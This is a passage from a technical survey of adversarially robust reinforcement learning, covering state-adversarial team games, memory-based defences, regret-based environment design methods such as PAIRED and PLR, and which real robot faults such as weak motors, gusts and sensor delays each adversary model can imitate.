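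Han and colleagues developed this concept for teams. In their state-adversarial Markov game, several agents share a reward, and each has its own adversary that chooses what that agent sees. If the agents' policies are fixed, the adversaries' joint problem is an ordinary MDP, as with one agent. But a team has an additional weakness, because the adversaries can show different things to different agents. Suppose two robots have to turn the same way at every junction, and both policies turn left at one junction and right at another. If both robots mistake the first junction for the second, they both turn right and stay together, but if only one makes that mistake, they separate.

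Han and colleagues use a game with two agents and two states to prove that a team may have no joint policy that is best in every state. In state s1, the agents earn 1 and move to s2 if they choose the same action. In s2, they earn 1 and stay there if they choose different actions. Otherwise they earn 0 and start the next step in s1. With γ = 0.99, agents that always choose different actions earn 0 from s1 and 100 from s2, while agents that each choose by coin toss earn 50 from either state. To earn 100 from s2, the agents must choose different actions whatever the adversaries show them, so they earn nothing from s1.

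Han and colleagues also state that a robust Nash equilibrium, one that holds whichever state the game is in, does not always exist, but the example they use to argue this has one. The example is a variant of the game in which matching actions keep the team in s1. They reason that an equilibrium in s1 requires the agents always to match, while an equilibrium in s2 requires them always to differ. But if both agents ignore what they see and choose their actions by coin toss, the actions match with probability 1/2. No single agent or adversary can change that probability, so none can move the value away from 50.

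The theorem is still true, because the three-state task is a counterexample. Suppose it had an equilibrium in which the agent plays π* and the adversary plays ν*. For any other policy π and any state,

worst-case value of π ≤ value of π against ν* ≤ value of π* against ν* = worst-case value of π*.

The policy π* would then be best in every state, which is impossible in this task. Adding a second agent whose actions have no effect turns the task into a team game. Han and colleagues mention a proof by He and colleagues (2023) that an equilibrium does exist if each adversary must relabel the states one-to-one, so that no two true states look the same.

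### When an attack leaves the best action unchanged

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, respond that tasks without a best robust policy are rare. They study an adversary that can only show the agent states with the same best action as the true state, judged by the ordinary task without attacks. The ordinary optimal policy then takes a best action whatever it sees, so its return is the same with or without an attack, and no policy can do better. In the three-state task, this adversary could only swap S2 and S3, and the ordinary optimal policy would keep its return of 100. An earlier version, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), introduced the same condition as an assumption.

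Whether this matters in practice depends on how often an adversary with budget ε stays within the restriction anyway. Li and colleagues assume a finite set of actions and prove that every exception lies within ε of a state where either two actions tie for best, or the optimal values jump and the best action changes with them. They conclude that in complex tasks the exceptions take up a volume of order ε^d, where d is the dimension of the state space.

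That estimate is right if ties occur only at isolated points. But when the optimal values vary smoothly, regions with different best actions usually meet along a boundary, and the states within ε of a boundary have a volume of order ε. For example, suppose a robot moves on a floor 10 metres square, and its best route switches from the left of a shelf to the right at a straight line across the floor. With ε = 0.1 metres, 2% of the floor is close enough to the line for the adversary to change which action looks best. If the tie occurred only at a single point, 0.03% of the floor would be close enough.

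However, mistakes near a smooth boundary lose little value, which supports the conclusion of Li and colleagues better than the volume estimate does. Suppose the optimal value of each action changes by at most L per metre. Then the best action at the false position ŝ is at most 2Lε worse than the best action at the true position s. Over an episode, the ordinary optimal policy loses at most 2Lε/(1 − γ), or 200Lε when γ = 0.99. The ordinary optimum is therefore close to the robust one when sensor errors are small and the task is smooth. This argument fails where the values jump, for example at the edge of a loading dock, where one wrong step ends the episode.

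A trained network only approximates the optimal values, and Li and colleagues prove by example that a small average error is not enough. Suppose a robot's network chooses the wrong action in a strip 1 millimetre wide every 10 centimetres along a corridor. The network is wrong in only 1% of positions, but with ε = 0.1 metres the adversary can always make the robot observe a position in one of these strips. If the largest error is small, only positions near a true boundary remain exposed in their example. Li and colleagues therefore argue that training should minimize the largest error instead of the average.

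### What an agent can recover from memory

The policies so far respond only to the latest observation. If the agent in the three-state task knows that it starts in S1, it can take A2 once and then A1 forever, which earns 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 whatever the adversary shows it. The agent doesn't need its observations because the transitions are deterministic, so it can work out its state from its own actions. The best memoryless policy earns 60.7 from the same start.

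If the agent doesn't know where it starts but can see its rewards, it can begin with A1. A reward of 1 means it is in S2 or S3, where it should keep taking A1. A reward of 0 means it is in S1, so it takes A2 once and then A1 forever. This plan earns 99 from S1 and 100 from the other two states, which is nearly the best possible from every starting state. The non-existence theorem therefore concerns memoryless policies, and Zhang and colleagues suggest trying history-dependent ones.

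When transitions are random, an agent has to weigh the evidence in its past observations and actions. A robot that was two metres from a shelf and moved half a metre towards it can reject a reading of three metres. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that if the adversary follows a fixed rule, the agent faces a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which it receives observations whose probabilities depend on the hidden state. The best policies for POMDPs generally use memory.

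They demonstrate this in a small grid with a target worth 1 and traps worth −1. The adversary can make the agent observe any of the four cells next to its true position. Without an attack, the ordinary optimal policy reaches the target easily, but the worst adversary can repeatedly lead it into a trap. They then gave this adversary's rule to a POMDP solver, which found a controller with eight memory states that earns close to the perfect reward under the same attack. This shows how much memory can help against a known distortion, but it doesn't establish a worst-case guarantee, because a new adversary could adapt to the controller.

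### Why even an approximate defence is hard to compute

When the adversary can adapt to the policy, the agent no longer faces a fixed observation rule. McMahan and colleagues model the defence as a turn-based game in which the attacker has four moves and the agent's choice of action is the fifth. The game is partially observable because the attacker knows the true state, while the agent sees only what the attacker lets through. The best defence and the attacker's best reply generally depend on the whole history. If the attacker's goal is to minimize the agent's return, any Nash equilibrium of this game gives an optimal defence. This result is consistent with the theorem on teams, which requires one pair of memoryless strategies to be in equilibrium from every state, because here both sides can use memory and the game has a given distribution of starting states.

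Even approximating the best defence is NP-hard, as mentioned earlier, and this remains true if both sides have to be memoryless. The proof by McMahan and colleagues turns any POMDP into a defence problem:

1. Start with a POMDP in which each state always produces the same observation. Any POMDP can be rewritten this way with at most a polynomial increase in size.
2. Use states as names for the observations, and let B(s) contain only the name of the observation that s produces.
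3. The adversary now has no choice about what to show. The best defence is the best policy for the POMDP, and finding even an approximately optimal one is NP-hard.

Even if the agent knows the relabelling in this construction perfectly, it loses information when several states look alike. This loss makes the problem difficult, rather than a clever opponent. Giving the adversary the option of showing the true state doesn't help the agent, because the adversary can still choose not to show it. The option doesn't hurt the agent either if each observation is named after a state that produces it, because the agent can then translate any true state it sees into the matching observation.

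The hard instances in the proof allow arbitrary groups of states to look alike. A range sensor that errs by at most 0.1 metres can only make states with similar true distances look alike, and the proof doesn't establish that defending against this more limited confusion is hard.

### Bounding the loss by how much behaviour changes

A developer who can't compute the best defence can still limit how much a false observation changes the agent's behaviour. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues relate this change to the loss in value. Let D be the largest total variation distance between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ), over all states s and all permitted false states ŝ. In every state, the policy's value without an attack exceeds its worst-case value by at most C × D, where

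C = 2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × the largest absolute reward.

The proof treats the attacked agent as a second policy and applies a known bound on the difference in value between two policies. For the coin-flip policy in the three-state task, D = 0, so the bound is 0, which matches the actual loss. For the ordinary optimum, D = 1 and the bound is 19,802, although the actual loss is 100.

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, C is 19,802. Returns then lie between 0 and 100, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 100, and the bound is uninformative once D exceeds about 0.005. For example, suppose a robot adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a motor command. If an attack shifts the average command by a small amount d, the total variation distance is about 0.4 d/σ. To keep it below 0.005, the attack must shift the command by less than about one eightieth of σ. For a deterministic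 policy, D can only be 0 or 1, so the bound either rules out any loss or gives no information.

Part of the looseness comes from the proof. Imagine an attacked and an unattacked agent that start in the same state and share their random draws as far as possible. At each step they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − D, and until their first difference they visit the same states and earn the same rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is therefore at most

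D / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γD)].

At γ = 0.99 and D = 0.005, this gives 33, compared with 99 from the original bound. At D = 0.01, it gives 50. No bound based only on D and γ can be tighter, because some tasks reach it exactly. In such a task, the agent earns 1 per step until its first wrong action and nothing after that. Over an effective horizon of 100 steps, a 1% chance of a fatal mistake per step halves the return. A useful guarantee for a particular robot therefore has to account for how much its mistakes would reduce the return.

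The bound gives a reason to prefer smooth policies, which respond similarly to similar observations, though it rarely guarantees a score. Zhang and colleagues use the bound to motivate a training penalty on changes in behaviour. The penalty can't replace the ordinary objective, since an agent that always takes A1 has D = 0 and still earns nothing from S1.

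## Proofs about adversaries that generate environments

An adversary that generates environments chooses the building a robot has to work in, rather than interfering with its sensors or motors. In Dennis and colleagues' method, the developer only has to specify which parameters of the task can vary, such as the positions of the shelves. The adversary sets these parameters, the agent plays an episode in the resulting environment, and both learn from the result.

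### Three levels and two routes

Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel by a long route or a shortcut, but can't tell in advance whether the shortcut is open. A careful policy takes the long route, while a riskier one tries the shortcut and turns back if it's closed.

| Level | Best possible return | Careful policy | Bold policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open shortcut | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Blocked shortcut | 4 | 4 | 1 |
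| Sealed loading bay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that minimizes return picks the sealed bay, which teaches the agent nothing. If the developer removes that level, the worst-case return is 4 for the careful policy and 1 for the bold one. Any chance of taking the shortcut lowers the return on the blocked level, so maximizing the worst-case return leads to the purely careful policy, which gives up 6 whenever the shortcut is open.

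The careful policy has a regret of 6 on the open level and 0 on the blocked one. For the bold policy, the regrets are 0 and 3. The sealed bay has a regret of 0 under either policy, so the developer doesn't need to find and remove it. If the agent must choose one policy, the bold one minimizes the maximum regret. If it can randomize and takes the shortcut with probability q, its regrets are 6(1 − q) and 3q. Both equal 2 when q = 2/3.

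In equilibrium, the adversary picks the open level with probability 1/3 and the blocked one with probability 2/3. Both policies then earn 4 on average, compared with 6 for a robot that knew the level, so neither side gains by deviating. Domain randomization over the two solvable levels would favour the bold policy if the developer happened to leave the shortcut open more than a third of the time, and the careful policy otherwise.

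### How PAIRED estimates regret

Developers rarely know the best possible return on a level, so Dennis and colleagues estimate regret with a second agent. Their algorithm, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), trains the agent that the developer wants, called the protagonist, alongside an antagonist that is on the adversary's side. Each round has four steps:

1. The adversary generates a level. In their mazes, it places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks, one at a time.
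2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes on that level.
3. The algorithm estimates the regret as the antagonist's highest return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the adversary and the antagonist to raise this number, and the protagonist to lower it.

On the sealed level, both agents earn 0 and so does the adversary. If the antagonist earns 10 by taking an open shortcut and the protagonist earns 4 by going the long way, the estimate is 6, and the adversary learns to generate more such levels until the protagonist takes the shortcut too. When the reward includes a bonus for speed, the antagonist earns the most on easy levels. The adversary therefore earns the most from the easiest level that the protagonist still fails, and the levels become harder as the protagonist improves.

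### Why an equilibrium gives minimax regret

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy if the three players are in a Nash equilibrium and the antagonist and adversary are playing their best joint reply to the protagonist. The proof treats the antagonist and adversary as a single player that chooses a level and a policy for it. This player's best choice is the level with the highest regret and an optimal policy for that level, so the estimated regret equals the true regret. The game between this player and the protagonist is zero-sum, so by the minimax theorem the protagonist's equilibrium strategy minimizes the worst-case regret.

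The warehouse example shows why the joint reply matters. Suppose both agents are careful and the adversary always blocks the shortcut. Neither agent gains by trying a blocked shortcut. The adversary gains nothing by opening it, because both agents would still take the long route and the estimated regret would stay at 0. This is a Nash equilibrium, yet the protagonist's true regret on the open level is 6. The estimate would reveal this regret only if the adversary opened the shortcut and the antagonist started using it at the same time.

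Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. This guarantee is strong if the antagonist is optimal on every level, but useless on levels where both agents fail.

They also prove that, in tasks with a clear notion of success, minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds on every level where success is possible. The proof assumes that such a policy exists and that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is wider than the spread of returns within either group. A policy that succeeds wherever possible then has a regret smaller than the gap on every level, while failing on a solvable level gives a regret of at least the gap.

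In one example, a policy earns 75 on each of five levels. Five other policies each earn 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth, with a different fifth level for each. If 75 counts as a success, the first policy succeeds on every level, but the others have a higher average (80 under equal weights), so maximizing the average selects a policy that fails on one level. Minimax regret selects the first policy because its worst regret is 25, compared with 100 for each of the others.

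This result holds only if the agent chooses a single policy. An agent that picks one of the other five at random earns 80 on average on every level, so its regret is only 20. No strategy has a lower worst-case regret, but this one fails in a fifth of episodes on every level. The minimax theorem allows such randomization, so an equilibrium by itself doesn't guarantee success on every solvable level. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) restates the guarantee for any Nash equilibrium that meets the reward conditions, but this claim is too broad unless the agent's policy is deterministic.

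### When the agent can see the level

A robot that could see whether the shortcut was open would take it only when it was, and its regret would be 0 on all three levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study agents with this kind of information. Their example is a mouse that searches a maze for cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner during training. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner does almost as well in training as one that has learned to find cheese.

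Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy whose average training return is within 0.01 of the best can get zero return on 1% of the levels, and if deployment consists entirely of such levels, its return there is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the lowest possible loses at most 0.01 on every level, and so at most 0.01 on average under any mixture of levels. If the adversary finds levels that are only close to the worst, the bound weakens in proportion to how far they fall short of the worst.

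The guarantee holds only if rewards on the rare levels are correct, and it covers only levels the adversary could have generated. *SPADE* (2026) trains a reasoning agent against an environment designer and proves that regret is 0 on every environment at any equilibrium in which neither side randomizes. It too assumes that one policy can be optimal on all environments.

### Replaying the hardest levels

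A generator that learns by gradient updates adapts slowly to changes in the agent. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) instead draws levels at random, scores how much the agent could still learn from each, and stores the highest-scoring ones for further training. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) analyses PLR as a game between the agent and two teachers. With probability p, the level comes from a teacher that maximizes regret, and otherwise from one that generates levels at random.

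Jiang and colleagues prove that the agent's worst-case regret at equilibrium exceeds the lowest achievable worst-case regret by at most 2(1 − p) times the range of possible returns. This limit is a fifth of the range when p = 0.9, but it grows to the whole range when p = 0.5, which makes the bound uninformative.

A short argument gives a bound that is often better. At equilibrium, the agent minimizes its average regret on the mixture of levels it faces. A minimax-regret policy has a regret of at most R* on every level, so the agent's average regret is also at most R*. The levels where the agent's regret is highest make up a fraction p of the mixture, so its worst-case regret is at most R*/p. If one policy can be optimal on every level, R* is 0 and the random levels do no harm at equilibrium, however common they are.

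Random levels can do harm when R* is positive. Jiang and colleagues construct a one-step task with two special levels and many ordinary ones. Suppose p = 0.5 and returns range from 0 to 10. Two of the agent's four actions each earn 10 on a different special level and nothing elsewhere. The other two each earn slightly more than 5 on one special level and slightly more than 2.5 on every ordinary level. Choosing between the first two actions with equal probability gives the lowest worst-case regret, 5. But the other two actions earn slightly more on average because of the random levels, and in one equilibrium the agent uses only those, with a regret of almost 7.5.

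The remedy is to train only on replayed levels. The agent still plays the random levels so that the algorithm can score them, but it doesn't update its policy on them. This makes p equal to 1, and any equilibrium policy then has minimax regret. Equilibrium policies also have minimax regret if PAIRED's adversary replaces the random generator, because both teachers then maximize regret.

These theorems assume exact regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) calls this intractable in complex environments because it requires an optimal policy for each level, so practical methods use substitutes. One substitute, from Jiang and colleagues, is the highest return the agent has ever had on a level minus the return it is now predicted to get. For a robot that has never tried the shortcut on the open level, both returns are 4, so the estimated regret is 0 and the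 level looks useless. Replay also can't store a level that the generator never produces.

### Why training may not reach the equilibrium

Neither Dennis and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues prove that training reaches an equilibrium. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) explain why the minimax theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem applies to a table of payoffs in which one side chooses probabilities over the rows and the other over the columns. For PAIRED's neural networks, regret is neither convex in the agent's parameters nor concave in the adversary's, so gradient training may never converge.

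Monette and colleagues simplify the adversary. It has no network and only assigns probabilities to a fixed list of levels, with a bonus for spreading them out, so it has exactly one best reply to each policy. It also learns much faster than the agent, which keeps it close to that reply. They prove that, within a bounded number of steps, training passes through a policy whose regularized worst-case regret is nearly flat, meaning that small changes to the parameters would barely reduce it.

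This was the first convergence guarantee for environment design, but it is only local, so a policy that satisfies it may be far from minimax regret. The proof also assumes that every level and every action has a minimum probability. The version Monette and colleagues recommend in practice relaxes these assumptions and usually replaces levels during training.

A global guarantee would be hard to obtain in general. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) studies an adversary that chooses once for the whole episode. Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard whether or not the agent may randomize, and with randomization the objective has local optima that are not global.

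### When the hardest levels teach nothing more

Minimax regret has a weakness even at an exact equilibrium. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with T-shaped mazes where the agent can't see whether the goal is on the left or the right. Reaching the goal earns 1 and choosing the wrong side earns −1. The best an agent can do is guess, which earns 0 on average and leaves a regret of 1 on both mazes. The adversary can also pick ordinary mazes, where the agent earns 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

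The regret on an ordinary maze can't exceed 0.9, so at equilibrium the adversary picks only T-mazes. An agent that guesses in T-mazes and fails every ordinary maze therefore satisfies minimax regret just as well as one that solves every ordinary maze. Beukman and colleagues call this problem regret stagnation. It arises when some levels have irreducible regret because the agent can't tell them apart in time.

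Their refinement, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, solves a series of games:

1. Find an equilibrium of the ordinary minimax-regret game, and note which levels the adversary uses.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour after every sequence of observations and actions that can occur on those levels.
3. Remove those levels and find a new equilibrium, in which the agent may change only the rest of its behaviour.
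4. Repeat until the adversaries have used every level.

In the example, the agent keeps guessing in T-mazes and then learns the ordinary mazes, where its observations are different. Beukman and colleagues prove that the regret on levels from earlier rounds stays the same and that the worst regret on the remaining levels never rises between rounds, so the agent keeps its original guarantee. But it may not reach the lowest possible regret on the remaining levels, because some of them may begin with observations for which its behaviour is already fixed.

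They tested an algorithm based on this idea, ReMiDi, on a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. When the agent can see which lever is correct, it gets 1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. When it can't, the rewards are 10 and −10. Guessing then gets about −9.7 on average, a regret of 19.7, while regret is at most 2 when the answer is visible. Robust PLR, the version of PLR that trains only on replayed levels, almost never trained on levels with a visible answer and did no better than chance on them. ReMiDi pulled the correct lever every time the answer was visible, and the two algorithms did equally well when it was hidden.

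Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to have irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that rough estimates of regret identify the irreducible levels less reliably. Their method also requires knowing whether a sequence of observations could have come from an earlier level, which is impractical in many tasks.

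Some newer methods replace regret with learnability, which for tasks with only success or failure is the success rate times the failure rate. This score is zero for levels the agent always or never solves, but it doesn't remove the T-maze problem, because an agent that guesses succeeds half the time. That gives the T-mazes the highest possible score, 0.25.

### What a fixed level reveals

An agent with memory can learn about a level that stays fixed for a whole episode, as it can with the doors that never move. Suppose the robot makes ten deliveries in an episode, without discounting, and the shortcut stays open or blocked throughout. The robot can try the shortcut on its first delivery and remember the result. If the shortcut is open, the robot's regret is 0. If it is blocked, the robot earns 1 + 9 × 4 = 37 instead of 40, so its regret is 3.

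Now suppose the adversary can choose before each delivery whether to open or block the shortcut. If it opens the shortcut at random with probability 1/3 each time, past deliveries don't help predict whether the shortcut will be open next. The lowest worst-case regret is 2 per delivery, or 20 in total. Memory helps much less when an adversary chooses a new perturbation at each step.

In robust MDP theory, a static adversary must keep the same transition probabilities for each state and action throughout, while a dynamic adversary may change them. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) cites a 2005 result that any policy that ignores history has the same value against both. Finding the best policy against the static adversary is NP-hard. Finding one against the dynamic adversary is easier and gives a lower bound on the value the agent can achieve against the static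 one.

Even finding the best response to a known mixture of levels can be hard. If the adversary's probabilities are fixed and the agent can't see the level, the agent has to find one policy with the best average return over several MDPs. This problem is a multi-model MDP, which *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lists as NP-hard. If the agent can see the level, the problem separates into one ordinary MDP per level.

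Dennis and colleagues also let a level's free parameters differ from step to step. In one experiment, their adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated one-legged robot at every step, but it observed only the time, so it could have chosen all the forces in advance. Past forces help an agent predict later ones only if the forces follow a pattern.

### The three games compared

The table compares takeovers in a PR-MDP, false observations in an SA-MDP and levels chosen to maximize regret.

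| | Takeovers | False observations | Generated levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the adversary controls | The executed action, with probability α | The observation, within ε of the true state | The layout or physical parameters |
| How often it moves | Every step | Every step | Usually once per episode |
| What it sees | The true state and the policy | The true state and the policy | The policy, but not the agent's moves during the episode |
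| Its objective | Low return | Low return | High regret |
| Whether an equilibrium exists | Yes, without memory or randomization | Not always, if one memoryless pair of strategies must hold from every state | Yes in finite games, if both sides can randomize |
| How hard it is to compute | Efficient for small, known MDPs | NP-hard for the best defence, even approximately | The agent's best reply alone can be NP-hard if it can't see the level |
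| What it promises | A minimum expected return from every state | Where one exists, the best worst-case return from every state | The lowest achievable bound on regret across all levels in the set |

When the adversary falsifies observations, an equilibrium exists in finite episodes with a given distribution of starting states, provided that both the agent and the adversary can use memory. However, its guarantee covers only the average over those starting states. The objective can also be chosen separately from the point of attack. For example, some defences against false observations use regret.

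A bound on regret does not guarantee a minimum return. The robot that takes the shortcut with probability 2/3 has a regret of 2 on both solvable levels, so its average return is 8 when the shortcut is open and 2 when it is blocked. The careful robot earns 4 on both. If a return below 4 is unacceptable, the developer should remove the unsolvable levels and train for worst-case return instead.

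## Which real changes each adversary can imitate

The guarantees in the last three sections hold against an adversary inside a model, but developers worry about deployment shifts such as a worn motor or a late sensor reading. A formulation covers a deployment shift if, at every step, its adversary has a permitted move that produces the same next-state probabilities and reward as the changed system. An adversary that always makes those moves reproduces the changed system exactly, so the policy's worst-case value is a lower bound on its value after the change.

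The results below are calculations from the definitions, not measurements of trained agents.

### Weak motors and heavy loads

With commands between −1 and 1, the NR-MDP's blend x = (1 − α)a + αb limits how far the adversary can change a command a:

−α(1 + a) ≤ x − a ≤ α(1 − a).

An adversary that always opposes the agent plays b = −a, which gives x = (1 − 2α)a. With α = 0.1, this has the same effect as a motor running at 80% of its strength. *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes actuator failures by a factor that multiplies the command, where 0.6 means a 40% loss of effectiveness. The adversary in an NR-MDP needs α = 0.2 to imitate that loss.

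Extra mass can have the same effect as weaker motors. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so a robot that is 25% heavier accelerates at 1/1.25 = 80% of the normal rate. If the motors' thrust is the only force on it, it moves exactly as the original robot would with motors at 80% strength. Tessler and colleagues informally liken a heavier robot to one with an adversary pushing against it.

| α | Weakest motor covered | Largest extra mass covered |
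|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 67% |

The rewards have to match too. Suppose the reward includes an energy penalty of 0.1x² per step. At full command, the NR-MDP bases the penalty on the executed action of 0.8, which gives 0.064, but the heavier robot uses full power, so its penalty is 0.1. With γ = 0.99, this difference of 0.036 per step could make the guarantee too high by as much as 3.6.

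The policy also has to be deterministic. To imitate a weak motor, the adversary must oppose each command, but in Tessler and colleagues' model it doesn't see which command a random policy has drawn. In the earlier example with reward |x| and α = 1/2, the coin toss guaranteed 1/2 against the adversary. A motor with 1 − 2α = 0 times its normal strength doesn't move, so the same coin toss earns 0.

Under this inequality, the adversary can weaken a command of 1 but can't strengthen it, so an NR-MDP with α = 0.1 covers a robot that is 25% heavier but not one that is 1% lighter. If the policy never commands more than half power, the adversary can also strengthen its commands, and α = 0.1 then covers motors from 70% to 110% of normal strength.

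The same limit applies to friction. Suppose a rougher floor adds drag worth 0.1 of full thrust. When the robot drives forward at full command, the drag reduces the effective command from 1 to 0.9, which the adversary could also do. When the robot brakes at full command, the drag changes the effective command from −1 to −1.1, which no blend of permitted actions can produce. Drag also complicates the calculation for mass, because it slows a heavier robot more gradually. If drag equals half of full thrust, a robot that is 25% heavier and braking at full power moves like the original robot with a command of −0.7. Imitating this requires α = 0.15, instead of the 0.1 needed without drag.

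Tessler and colleagues compare the NR-MDP to a constant interfering force, but its adversary can imitate such a force only when commands are moderate. With α = 0.1, it can imitate a constant force worth 0.05 of full thrust only if the commands stay between −0.5 and 0.5. Nie and colleagues' bounded push suits this case better. With a limit of 0.2, it can imitate any constant offset up to 0.2, and motors at 80% to 120% of normal strength, provided the simulator accepts actions beyond the usual range.

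### Forces that no motor can produce

Control theorists distinguish matched disturbances, which enter the system through the same channels as the control input, from unmatched ones, which enter elsewhere. A controller could cancel a matched disturbance directly if its size were known. Cheng and colleagues supplement a trained policy with a controller that estimates both kinds while the robot runs but cancels only the matched part.

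*L1Quad* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) treats the controls of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, as one thrust along the body's vertical axis and three turning moments. Errors in these four quantities are matched, while a force perpendicular to that axis, such as a side wind on a level drone, is unmatched. *L1-MPPI* (2026) makes the same division because a quadrotor's rotors can accelerate it only along its own vertical axis.

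Suppose a gust accelerates a hovering drone sideways at 1 m/s². After a tenth of a second, the drone is still level but drifts at 0.1 m/s. No action leads to this combination of tilt and speed, because the drone has to tilt before its rotors can move it sideways. Raising α doesn't change this, since even an adversary with complete control of the rotors can't push a level drone sideways. The gust is therefore outside every NR-MDP and PR-MDP for this drone. The drone can still withstand the gust by leaning about 6 degrees into the wind, so an agent can sometimes handle a change that the adversary can't imitate.

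Whether a change is matched depends on the machine. A robot arm bolted to the floor with a motor at every joint can produce any small change in its joint accelerations by changing its torques, so a heavier tool in its grip is a matched disturbance. A walking robot's trunk has no motor of its own, so a shove to it is generally unmatched.

It also depends on what the policy's actions are. Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, work with a four-legged robot whose policy sets target positions for the joints 50 times a second. A simpler controller turns these into torques 1,000 times a second:

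torque = K_p (target − position) − K_d × speed,

where K_p and K_d are fixed gains. To imitate a motor at 80% strength, an adversary has to move the target by 0.2 × torque / K_p. For a joint at rest half a radian from its target, that is 0.1 radians. But the joint starts to move, and the required correction changes over the next 20 controller updates, while the adversary can set only one target for all of them. A weak motor is then only approximately an action change. Dao and Fern compared learned corrections to the targets with learned corrections to the torques, which can vary at every controller update, and the torque corrections led to the best retrained policy.

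Corrections of this kind offer a way to apply the coverage test to a real machine. *An Imitation from Observation Approach to Transfer Learning with Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) describes an older method, grounded action transformation, that works in two stages:

1. A model trained on data from the target environment predicts the state that the agent's action would lead to there.
2. An inverse model of the simulator finds the action that would lead to that state in the simulator.

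*ASAP* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to find a correction to add to the actions recorded on a real humanoid robot so that the simulator follows the recorded motion. If such a correction reproduces the real motion, a developer can use it to calculate the necessary budget. A command of 0.5 that acts like 0.35 needs α = 0.15/1.5 = 0.1 in an NR-MDP, and one that acts like 0.65 needs α = 0.15/0.5 = 0.3. If no correction removes all the error, part of the shift is unmatched or happens faster than the policy acts.

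### Rare failures and permanent ones

In a PR-MDP, every transition keeps at least a share 1 − α of its normal probability:

P_new(s, a, s′) ≥ (1 − α) P(s, a, s′).

Suppose a robot always reaches 1 m/s after a certain command. With 25% more mass it always reaches 0.8 m/s, so the probability of its original outcome falls from 1 to 0. This shift fails the test for every α below 1, and so would the shift caused by 0.1% more mass. A shift can also fail when the robot's speed varies randomly. If the speed is normally distributed and the extra mass lowers its mean, the highest speeds lose almost all of their former probability.

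The PR-MDP can cover occasional faults as large as the robot's own actions allow. If a wheel controller drops 5% of commands at random and the robot stops for one step each time, α = 0.05 covers the fault, provided that stopping is an available action. The PR-MDP can also cover a faulty sensor. Suppose 5% of range readings are nonsense, and a deterministic, memoryless policy reacts to them with actions that are wrong for the robot's true position. Each of those is still an available action, so α = 0.05 covers the sensor however far off the readings are.

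For the PR-MDP guarantee to apply, faults must be rare at every step, whatever has just happened. Tessler and colleagues compare the PR-MDP to a sudden push, but a push lasting a tenth of a second spans five decisions of a policy that acts 50 times a second. If such pushes start every 55 steps on average, they affect only 9% of steps, which is below α = 0.1, but once a push has started, the next step is certain to be affected. A PR-MDP adversary with α = 0.1 has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking over five steps in a row from a given step, while these pushes start about once in 55 steps. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply, even if the push has exactly the same effect as one of the robot's own actions.

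### Sensor errors and delays

An SA-MDP with ε = 10 centimetres covers a range sensor that always reads 8 centimetres too far, since the adversary can add 8 centimetres to every reading. It covers random noise only if the noise has a limit. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, about 4.6% of readings are off by more than 10 centimetres, and an episode of 100 steps almost certainly contains at least one of them. With ε = 20 centimetres, the chance that an episode contains an error larger than ε falls to about 0.6%.

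When an observation arrives late, the agent acts on an old state. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) points out that this hurts most in systems that change fast. The SA-MDP adversary can show the agent an old state only if the state has moved no further than ε in the meantime. A robot driving at 2 m/s covers 0.1 metres in 50 milliseconds, so ε = 0.1 is just enough for its position. At 10 m/s, the same ε covers a delay of at most 10 milliseconds. Each part of the observation has to meet the limit separately. If the robot also observes its speed and brakes at 4 m/s², a speed reading 50 milliseconds old is wrong by 0.2 m/s, so ε must be at least 0.2 for the speed.

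An adversary needs memory to replay an old observation, but Zhang and colleagues define the adversary's move as a function of the current state alone. The guarantee for a memoryless policy still applies, because memory doesn't help the adversary against such a policy. Slow computation and slow motors count towards the same limit. According to *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025), only the sum of the delays in sensing, computing and acting matters for decisions, so delays of 20, 20 and 10 milliseconds are equivalent to the 50-millisecond delay in the example.

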